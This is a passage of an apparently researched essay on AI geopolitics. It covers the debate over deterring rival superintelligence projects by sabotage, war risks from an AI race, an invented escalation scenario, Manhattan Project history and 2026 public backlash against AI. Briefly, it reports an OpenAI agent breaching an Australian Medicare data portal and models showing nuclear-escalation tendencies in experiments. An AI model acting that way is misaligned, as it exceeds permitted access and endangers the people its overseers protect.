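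Two of the conditions are that the state developing the AI should let rivals verify what it is doing and should not protect its data centres so heavily that rivals can't sabotage them. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at his centre, developed these points in a reply to critics, published in AI Frontiers in September 2025. They argue that wary states won't accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it, so the ability to sabotage could make an agreement enforceable.

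### The objections to MAIM

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the standoff would be stable, as do several other critics.

One difficulty is that states may not be able to see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons:

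- Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American counterparts.
- A breakthrough may come faster than intelligence agencies can report it.
- Research takes place at many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States.
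- Spying that reveals a rival's progress also reveals how to copy it, so the rival may treat it as an attack.

Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They might then recommend unnecessary sabotage. Or they might miss a new kind of model and react too late. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that poor visibility comes with any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least calls for inspections and ways to verify where chips are. They are right that abandoning MAIM would leave the uncertainty in place. But a state that has announced it will sabotage dangerous projects, and has trained people to do so, is probably quicker to act on a mistaken report, and its rival has more reason to hide.

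A second worry is that nobody knows what should trigger sabotage. Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps, at different speeds in different fields (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). David Abecassis, whose critique the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published, worries instead that the final stage could take days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research is a usable red line, and that most projections put superintelligence months or years after it. They add that a threat can work without precise limits. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit lies.

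That comparison helps them less than it seems to. Anyone who shuts down a country's power grid knows they are attacking it, but a laboratory could begin autonomous research without realizing it. At Google DeepMind, for example, people still had to edit most code changes in October 2026. If that share fell gradually to zero, rivals would see no clear starting point, and the company's own managers might disagree about when autonomous research had begun.

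Even successful sabotage might only delay a determined state. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. If superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the programme costs 20, giving up is worth nothing, and continuing is worth 100 times the chance of escaping sabotage, minus 20. The state should continue unless it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 80%. Mazarr doubts that either country could sabotage the other so effectively, because he thinks neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

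Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI development much more fragile. The largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also say that MAIM could be useful without stopping a rival, by making it spend money on protection instead of research or choose safer methods than autonomous AI research. They argue that if the rival ignored every warning and hardened its data centres, others would have ample proof of its belligerent intentions. This last argument is dangerous because a state that wanted only to protect itself from sabotage would also harden its data centres, and MAIM would give it a particularly good reason to.

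Escalation may also be hard to limit. The RAND critics warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself coercion, which makes sabotage self-defence. They say that agreed steps and regular communication would make the existing danger easier to manage, and that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Having a milder option such as sabotage could therefore prevent a war, but it could also tempt leaders who would never have considered an open attack. A cyberattack on a power station might black out a hospital or an air base as well as a data centre, and the victim would have to decide quickly whether that was deliberate.

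Finally, critics say that the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In the Cold War, neither side could gain by attacking first because the other was sure to be able to strike back, whereas MAIM relies on the constant possibility that somebody will attack first. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add that retaliation would be less reliable and that a state might not know who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ, and say that the comparison was meant as a teaching aid, not as proof. They argue that sabotage stops a project directly, so it doesn't require retaliation and can discourage a state that doesn't know who is responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

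With this reply, they can no longer cite the long absence of nuclear war, which is the best evidence that this kind of deterrence works. The comparison with Iran also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that China and the United States, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons they could use to answer an attack.

Much of the disagreement is about whether data centres should be easy to attack. Burdette and Demelash would protect them by spreading them out, hardening them and building spares. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's projects to remain vulnerable to attack, since an invulnerable project would force its rivals to choose between surrender and war. Protection is the better policy if AI changes the balance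 of power slowly, because a state that can't easily stop its rival would still have time to adapt. If one country could gain permanent dominance within months, the competition would be at its most dangerous, but MAIM would also make the most sense, because protecting that country's data centres would remove its rivals' mildest way to respond.

### How the race itself makes war more likely

States could also end up at war without anyone deciding to stop a rival's AI project. Rendall and colleagues describe three features of a race that make this more likely.

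The first is automation. As weapons become faster, leaders have less time to think, and some may hand decisions to machines. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" that partly automated the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues think something similar might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. AI might make calmer decisions than people do, but it could also miss things that people grasp intuitively, or an enemy could trick it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite experiments in which current language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. They also fear that faster decisions will leave leaders too little time to call each other on a hotline. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is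 useful but modest, because it doesn't cover the systems those people rely on to know whether an attack has begun.

The balance of power would also become harder to judge. Because tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading, two governments could each conclude that they were ahead. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had disabled its weapons. Both could then expect to win, which would remove one of the usual reasons for avoiding war. Essays by Kreps and colleagues differ on whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

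Fear of being overtaken adds to the pressure to attack. Historians since Thucydides have seen shifts in power as a cause of war, and an intelligence explosion could shift power much faster than anything they studied. An AI race would also give the United States and China another reason to care who controls Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. That could tip their existing dispute over the island into war even if neither attacked a data centre.

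Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race anyway, because a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment to make its AI safe, and then oversee an international safety system from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seemed to assume China would not launch a preventive war while the lead was growing, and that the United States could afterwards either intimidate China into accepting the system or disarm it with acceptable losses. His plan depends on American leaders using the lead for safety, and on Chinese leaders trusting them to do so. A lead with plenty of time to spare might justify hoping that American leaders would use it for safety, but it would make it harder to believe that Chinese leaders would trust them.

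Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether a narrow lead would let one country dominate another. If AI ability were measured in numbered levels, they suggest, a country might need to be at level 30 while its rival was at level 15, rather than just one level ahead. If so, states would have more warning, and attacking at the first sign of a rival's lead would probably be a mistake.

### Is China racing?

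Whether the United States needs to fear losing depends partly on whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that characterised the nuclear arms race, and they say China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors may believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat for their own benefit.

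Mazarr's account of Chinese opinion is similar. He says most reports agree that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, rather than a sudden moment of strategic defeat. They also think that open-source models, which anyone can download, will win China influence around the world even if they are somewhat less capable. A government that wanted a secret monopoly on superintelligence would be unlikely to let its leading companies give their models away.

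The evidence on the other side is weaker but not negligible. China's 2017 plan for AI was a national strategy, and Arnold notes that its top laboratories say they aim for global AI leadership by 2030. He also says that both countries' policies have tended to speed up AI development, with few limits on developing the strongest models. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite a contrary report, an October 2025 NBC News article about Chinese discussion of superintelligence. DeepSeek's success also showed how poorly outsiders understood what Chinese companies could do.

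Chinese companies also have far fewer advanced chips than American ones. This gives the Chinese government good reason to talk about gradual progress and practical uses even if it privately wants superintelligence, so its public behaviour is weaker evidence of its wishes than it would be if it had enough chips to race easily. China probably wants to lead the world in AI, but there is no public evidence of a crash programme to build superintelligence. As in any trust dilemma, American officials who assumed that China had such a programme could help push it into starting one, and Chinese officials could make the same mistake about the United States.

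### An illustration: a crisis that neither side wants

The countries and numbers in this example are invented. Neither government wants war, and the company at the centre of the crisis is trying to be careful.

1. A company in country A builds a model that is extremely good at AI research. It worries about misuse, so it doesn't release the model and stops publishing its methods. Its use of electricity doubles, partly because of safety tests.
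2. Analysts in country B notice the silence and the electricity. They had put the chance of an intelligence explosion in A at 10%. They think that they would see these signs 80% of the time if there were one and 20% of the time if there were not, so they raise their estimate to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.
3. B's leaders want more information before they do anything, so they send hackers into the company's network. A's security staff find them. The same access would let the hackers ruin a training run, so A can't tell whether B is spying or preparing sabotage.
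4. A's government moves the project to a guarded military site. B's analysts can no longer see it. They consider this move twice as likely if A is hiding an intelligence explosion, and their estimate rises to about 47%.
5. B asks for an inspection. The company fears that inspectors will copy its methods, so A offers a visit in three months. B's advisers say that three months may be too late.
6. B secretly corrupts the next training run, which seems the mildest way to gain time. A's engineers trace the damage. A's generals expect an attack on the site next, and prepare to disable B's data centres in case it comes.
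7. B discovers those preparations and cuts off the site's power before A can act. The blackout also disables a military radar. A's warning system, which uses AI, reports that an attack has probably begun, and A's president has a few minutes to decide whether to strike back.

Arnold calls the reasoning in the last two steps a preemptive spiral, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. B's mistake came much earlier, when it took a developer's caution for concealment. Inspections agreed on before the crisis could have corrected it at the second step, when B still thought an intelligence explosion unlikely. By the fifth step, A could no longer open the site quickly without seeming to give in to a threat, and B had less reason to believe what it would be shown.

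Most crises would stop before the last step. If each step after the first had a 60% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the last would be about 5%. That is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely. But companies will probably continue to build powerful models and keep some of them private, so many such crises could begin. If ten did, each with the same odds, the chance that at least one would reach the last step would be about 38%, unless governments learned from the earlier ones.

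## What happened when well-meaning scientists built the atomic bomb?

That crisis is invented, but fear of a rival has led people to build a dangerous technology before. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project to prevent a catastrophe, and they worked for a democracy at war with Nazi Germany. The project is therefore a fair test of whether good motives can prevent a struggle over a powerful technology.

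### A race against a rival that was not racing

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Franklin Roosevelt about recent research on uranium. Einstein warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port (letter reproduced in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Einstein (1939) ended by noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. According to the Library of Congress (2020), the two men also wanted Roosevelt to appoint a contact for the physicists, and indirectly asked for money. The letter didn't reach Roosevelt until October, after the war in Europe had begun.

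According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, American fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who led the American project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence about German work, and assumed that German scientists knew what his own did and had acted on it. The Germans did know much the same, but they judged a bomb too difficult to build during the war and gave it lower priority at about the time the Americans moved from research to production.

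By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not accept this as final, because nobody could explain away reports that Germany had enough uranium. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who was following the Allied armies to inspect captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon.

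### Why the work went on

By then the project had purposes that did not depend on Germany having a bomb. Groves (1945) argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, dated 23 April, that the bomb should win the war sooner and save American lives, and that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. His colleagues most often said they stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives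 in the war against Japan and planned to worry about its future afterwards, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about the work.

Security officers forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his departure couldn't start a wider protest. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, could protest together when the board dismissed Altman in 2023.

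Rotblat's departure may not have been entirely voluntary. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the British pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to go home, and it suited them to remove non-British members of their team. Rotblat had also stayed for about nine months after the dinner. If Brown is right, there is even less evidence that individual consciences could have slowed the project.

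### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they began after Compton briefed the staff on the advice that a government committee was preparing. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, warned that the United States couldn't stay ahead for long:

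- Scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics, so secrecy would protect the American lead for a few years at most.
- The United States couldn't buy up all the uranium, since the Soviet Union almost certainly had some.
- A larger arsenal wouldn't make Americans safe, because a rival that feared being outgunned would be tempted to attack first.

In June 1945, a group of Manhattan Project scientists warned in the Franck Report that without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in 1949.

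They recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island, then offering to give it up if others accepted supervision. They believed that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way of a deal, and that nobody would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it on a city. If an agreement looked hopeless, they preferred to keep the bomb hidden for as long as possible, so that other countries entering the race would have only guesswork to go on. But they admitted that secrecy could also make others suspicious.

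The project's authorities were so angry that they blacked out some sentences in every copy of the scientists' report. Eight weeks after the scientists finished it, the United States bombed Hiroshima without first demonstrating the bomb. In a 1963 interview transcript from Nuclear Secrecy, Groves described the scientists' debates as academic discussions. His own orders had been to end the war sooner. The government could use the bomb without the agreement of the scientists whose skill had made it possible.

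A demonstration might not have prevented the race either. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs were already passing the project's secrets to the Soviet Union, and seeing the bomb explode on an island could have sped up Soviet work. But a demonstration would probably have made the offers of cooperation that the United States soon made more believable.

### Plans to share control

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how ideas that would normally have seemed naive became official policy within months of Hiroshima. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-in-command, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote most of the committee's plan.

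The consultants didn't think inspecting national programmes would be enough, since the same materials could go into power stations or bombs. They proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself. Anyone else found doing such work would plainly be breaking the rules. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country could seize them all if the system collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment. It also relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, which doesn't work reliably.

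President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan and changed it. Five days after Baruch presented it in June, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a rival proposal.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the dangerous work | A UN authority, which also mines and refines the uranium | The authority, while private companies mine and refine | National governments, with two UN committees to exchange information and oversee compliance |
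| First step | Setting up the authority and gradually sharing information | A survey of uranium and thorium, including Soviet supplies | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end, with no date for stopping production | Once controls and punishments are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment for cheating | Left mostly to the other countries | Swift and certain, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

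In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said that before a country would give up a winning weapon "it must have more than words to reassure it". The Soviet Union had the same difficulty with his plan, because it would have had to reveal its uranium supplies while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue with the deal.

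The Americans found Gromyko's order just as unattractive, because they would have had to destroy their bombs before they could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. They had sent most of their army home and, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, saw the bomb as their protection against Soviet troops in Europe.

Whichever country went first had to trust the other to keep its word after gaining the advantage, which is a commitment problem. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each side, failed talks are worth 0, and a side that has done its part loses 30 if the other then backs out. The side that acts first must be at least 75% confident that the other will follow. If they could split the agreement into small exchanges, each risking only 3, they could begin with about 23% confidence that the rest would follow. But some steps could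 not be divided or undone, such as giving the Americans a full list of Soviet nuclear sites, which would have shown their bombers where to strike.

Better sequencing probably wouldn't have saved the talks. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the Truman administration had also lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. Baruch spent much of his effort attacking the veto, but the veto hardly mattered, because a country that broke the treaty would face the threat of war with or without one. On 31 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved his proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council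 then kept the plan from taking effect.

### Four years of monopoly

Several influential people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. Zaidi and Dafoe list the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured force. George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or lose its atomic facilities. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist, wanted to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace, and one listener remembered him calling for a nuclear attack.

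*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows how officers presented a preventive attack as defence. General Orvil Anderson argued that an enemy who builds a force intended to destroy the United States has already committed an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage under MAIM in much the same way. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll urged the United States to redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that Truman should consider this and marked the relevant paragraphs for him.

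Truman rejected the idea. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", he wrote in his memoirs. When Anderson publicly recommended a preventive war in 1950, the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. Principle was only part of the explanation, however. The public was tired of war, and a strike might not have worked:

- The United States had about seven bombs in early 1946, when one group of planners assumed 196. It had 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948.
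- Its planners didn't know where many of the Soviet atomic sites were.
- The Soviet army could probably have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year.
- A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of the country's industry, but might make its people more determined to fight.

American officials also thought they had plenty of time. One war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and Groves likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible intelligence about Soviet progress could have pushed the government towards war, which fits Burdette and Demelash's finding about how much leaders' beliefs matter. Complacency may have helped keep the peace, but it also led the government to underestimate the coming race.

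The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable, according to the historian David Holloway. The United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed. The number of nuclear warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. *America's Cold Warrior* recounts that after the Korean War began in 1950, Truman approved a strategy called NSC-68 and tripled the defence budget. Neither country has ever used a nuclear weapon against the other.

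### What carries over to AI

The scientists' good motives helped start the race. They feared a German bomb that Germany wasn't seriously trying to build, and the weapon they built in response led the Soviet Union to speed up its own work. If China is not racing to build superintelligence, American developers who race out of fear that it is could repeat this mistake. Good motives also didn't give the scientists control over the bomb. Szilard helped persuade the government to start the project but couldn't persuade it to demonstrate the bomb before using it.

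The United States didn't try to conquer the Soviet Union while it had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, which is more encouraging. But it held back partly because it had too few bombs to be sure of winning, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a country would behave if superhuman AI gave it a reliable way to disarm everyone else. The long peace that followed is better evidence that an arms race need not end in war, although it is only one case.

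AI differs from the bomb in ways that make the comparison less reliable. Bombs need uranium and large factories, so Franck and colleagues could propose tracking every pound of uranium mined. Governments could do something similar with AI chips but not with algorithms. Even uranium was hard to track, as the surprise Soviet bomb test of 1949 showed.

The American government also owned the bomb project from the start. Rotblat could leave, but he couldn't found a rival laboratory. AI developers can found rival companies, as Musk and Anthropic's founders did, and they can refuse a government's terms. This freedom gives well-meaning developers more power than the physicists had, but it also leads to contests between companies, and between companies and the state, that the Manhattan Project avoided.

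The ability to build atomic bombs also spread more slowly than advanced AI is spreading. Britain didn't test a bomb until 1952, France until 1960 and China until 1964, whereas the leading AI companies are only months apart. Governments therefore have less time to negotiate over AI, and the UN commission took most of 1946 just to reach a vote. A leader in AI might also gain strength much faster than the United States did. The Americans had about a dozen bombs two years after Hiroshima, while a company can copy a finished model onto every suitable computer it has.

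Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can be sure of striking back, while they see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful. Hiroshima also showed everyone what the bomb could do before governments began to negotiate, but people may have to decide what to do about superhuman AI without having seen anything comparable.

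## How might an unprepared public and its institutions react?

Officials and voters may have to respond to superhuman AI when only a few companies have seen it. If they are badly prepared, their response could start a struggle for control even if the companies behave well.

### What "unprepared" means

It is easy to call a society unprepared, so it helps to split the word into questions that have checkable answers. For the United States and its allies in late 2026, most of the answers were discouraging:

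| Question | Answer in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is there an accepted rule about who may direct the strongest AI? | No. Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in court, and the White House accord had no legal force. |
| Do officials learn of serious incidents quickly? | Not always. Australia's government took about three months to learn of one. |
| Can outsiders verify what developers have? | Partly. METR worked inside Anthropic, but the public could not see most of its best evidence. |
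| Is there a plan for people whose income AI takes away? | Only existing welfare schemes, which may not cope with sudden mass job loss. |
| Can institutions decide before the technology changes again? | Often not, if progress keeps accelerating. |

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A similar delay in learning about a new model could matter much more, because at the rate METR reported in November, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows by nearly 80% in three months.

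### A century of change in a decade

Institutions may have little time to react. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by at most about 4% a year. AI's could grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold.

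Suppose AI and people each contribute 100 units of research effort. If those trends held, a year later people would contribute 104 and AI 2,500, a 13-fold increase in the total. Technology would advance less than 13 times as fast, because many experiments are slow or expensive. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than particle physics or drug development. They also expect shortages of electricity and chips to slow the growth of computing power, probably within a decade. But even a small part of that growth would be far beyond what governments are used to.

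"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates how faster technological progress could affect decisions with a scenario in which everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the decade after 1925. About 200 days would have passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test. If political events had sped up as well, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led the government to choose a much riskier course.

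People would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through a century of normal progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology moved ten times as fast, a legislature that took two years to pass a law would fall behind by what is now 20 years of technological change. AI advisers could help officials to think, but officials would still have to read the advice, debate it and vote.

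### Attacks, votes and a lawsuit

In 2026, some people were already reacting badly to much slower change. On 10 April, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and security staff put out the fire. Police later arrested a 20-year-old Texas man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. A federal complaint alleges that he intended to kill Altman and was carrying a document that listed other AI executives (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*).

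The suspect's writings suggest he feared extinction more than unemployment. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay in which he asked why humans would knowingly create something more advanced than themselves, and answered that "a few insecure men at the top decided so". In December he had written "it's time to actually act" in an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and a moderator had warned him about calls for violence. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages in two years and had no other involvement. He pleaded not guilty in May. According to AP's *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI*, his lawyer blamed a mental health crisis and said he had publicly supported peaceful measures, and the judge granted her request for a mental health evaluation.

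Two days after the fire, two people allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car, though it is unclear whether they were targeting him. Earlier that month, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers".

A few violent people, one of them possibly ill, are weak evidence of what the public thinks. The campaigners whose concerns were closest to the suspect's stated fears condemned him. Anthony Aguirre, CEO of the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI also warned that people with legitimate concerns are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to be heard.

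In the November midterm elections, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers counted slightly differently, and some headlines exaggerated the results. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six places that specifically voted for a ban, despite its title. Many of the other measures apply only to large sites, typically those using more than 25 megawatts, or impose a pause of about 180 days.

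These votes were mostly about living near a data centre. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes an organiser in northern Florida who said that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Residents elsewhere complained about water use, air pollution and noise. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that in Ohio, which held 21 of the votes, an October poll found that 55% of adults opposed data centres in their communities, and worries about electricity bills and the power grid were as common in cities as in farming areas.

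It is less clear how much AI and data centres mattered to voters nationally. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called them a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. But in a pre-election poll of Wisconsin voters, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

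Local bans have also done little to slow construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 bans had delayed only three developments, which would use 2.3 gigawatts in total, while the industry expects to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. Broader opposition, including protests and lawsuits, seems to have had more effect. Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) describes an estimate that this opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, more than in the previous ten months. Some of that rise may only reflect companies planning more data centres.

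Nine days after the elections, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices (Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They cited warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

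### When anger about costs becomes a struggle over control

The voters and the nonprofits mostly wanted different things. A household that objects to its electricity bill might accept a data centre if the company paid for the extra power. The nonprofits wanted to stop the development itself, which no payment to their members would achieve. One way to distinguish these disputes is to ask whether money would settle them.

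Some of the November votes were about both the local effects of data centres and public control over them. Voters in one place in Kansas passed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. Elsewhere, voters required public approval before construction. These voters chose to keep the decision for themselves instead of asking their councils to negotiate better terms. In Memphis, Tennessee, local groups had also protested against the pollution from Musk's xAI facility and the lack of public oversight.

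People probably make this shift when they stop believing that anyone will compensate them. The Trump administration had already persuaded technology companies to promise to cover their own electricity costs, but this did little to change voters' minds. Political spending can deepen the distrust. Mother Jones reports that Musk spent $474 million on the 2026 elections, backing Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates. According to one campaign group, technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents of data centres by about 100 to 1. A resident who loses a dispute over water with one of these companies may decide that it has too much power.

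Worry about jobs could lead many more people who are angry about costs to fight over who controls AI. Nearly two-thirds of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, according to a Stanford report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US national income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 could be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half (International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026). That figure doesn't show that AI is responsible. Unemployment was only 4.0% in November, so if AI is weakening workers' position, it isn't yet doing so mainly through job losses.

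Suppose AI is about to take over the job of a worker who earns $60,000 a year, and the government offers her $70,000 a year from taxes on AI companies. If she is sure the payments will continue, she should accept. If she thinks there is only a 60% chance they will, the offer is worth $42,000 a year to her, and she would do better to fight for her job if she thought she could save it. The government would have to offer $100,000 a year to make up for her doubts, or make her about 86% confident in the original promise.

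A worker has good reason to doubt a promise to look after her once AI replaces her, because her main bargaining power is her ability to stop working. After she is replaced, a strike would put no pressure on anyone. This is another case of the commitment problem, with workers as the side that expects to become weaker. They have an incentive to resist while employers still need them, and to hold out for a say in how AI is used rather than accept a larger payment. A government or company that sincerely means to look after them may be surprised by how little its offer reassures them.

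### What players did in simulated crises

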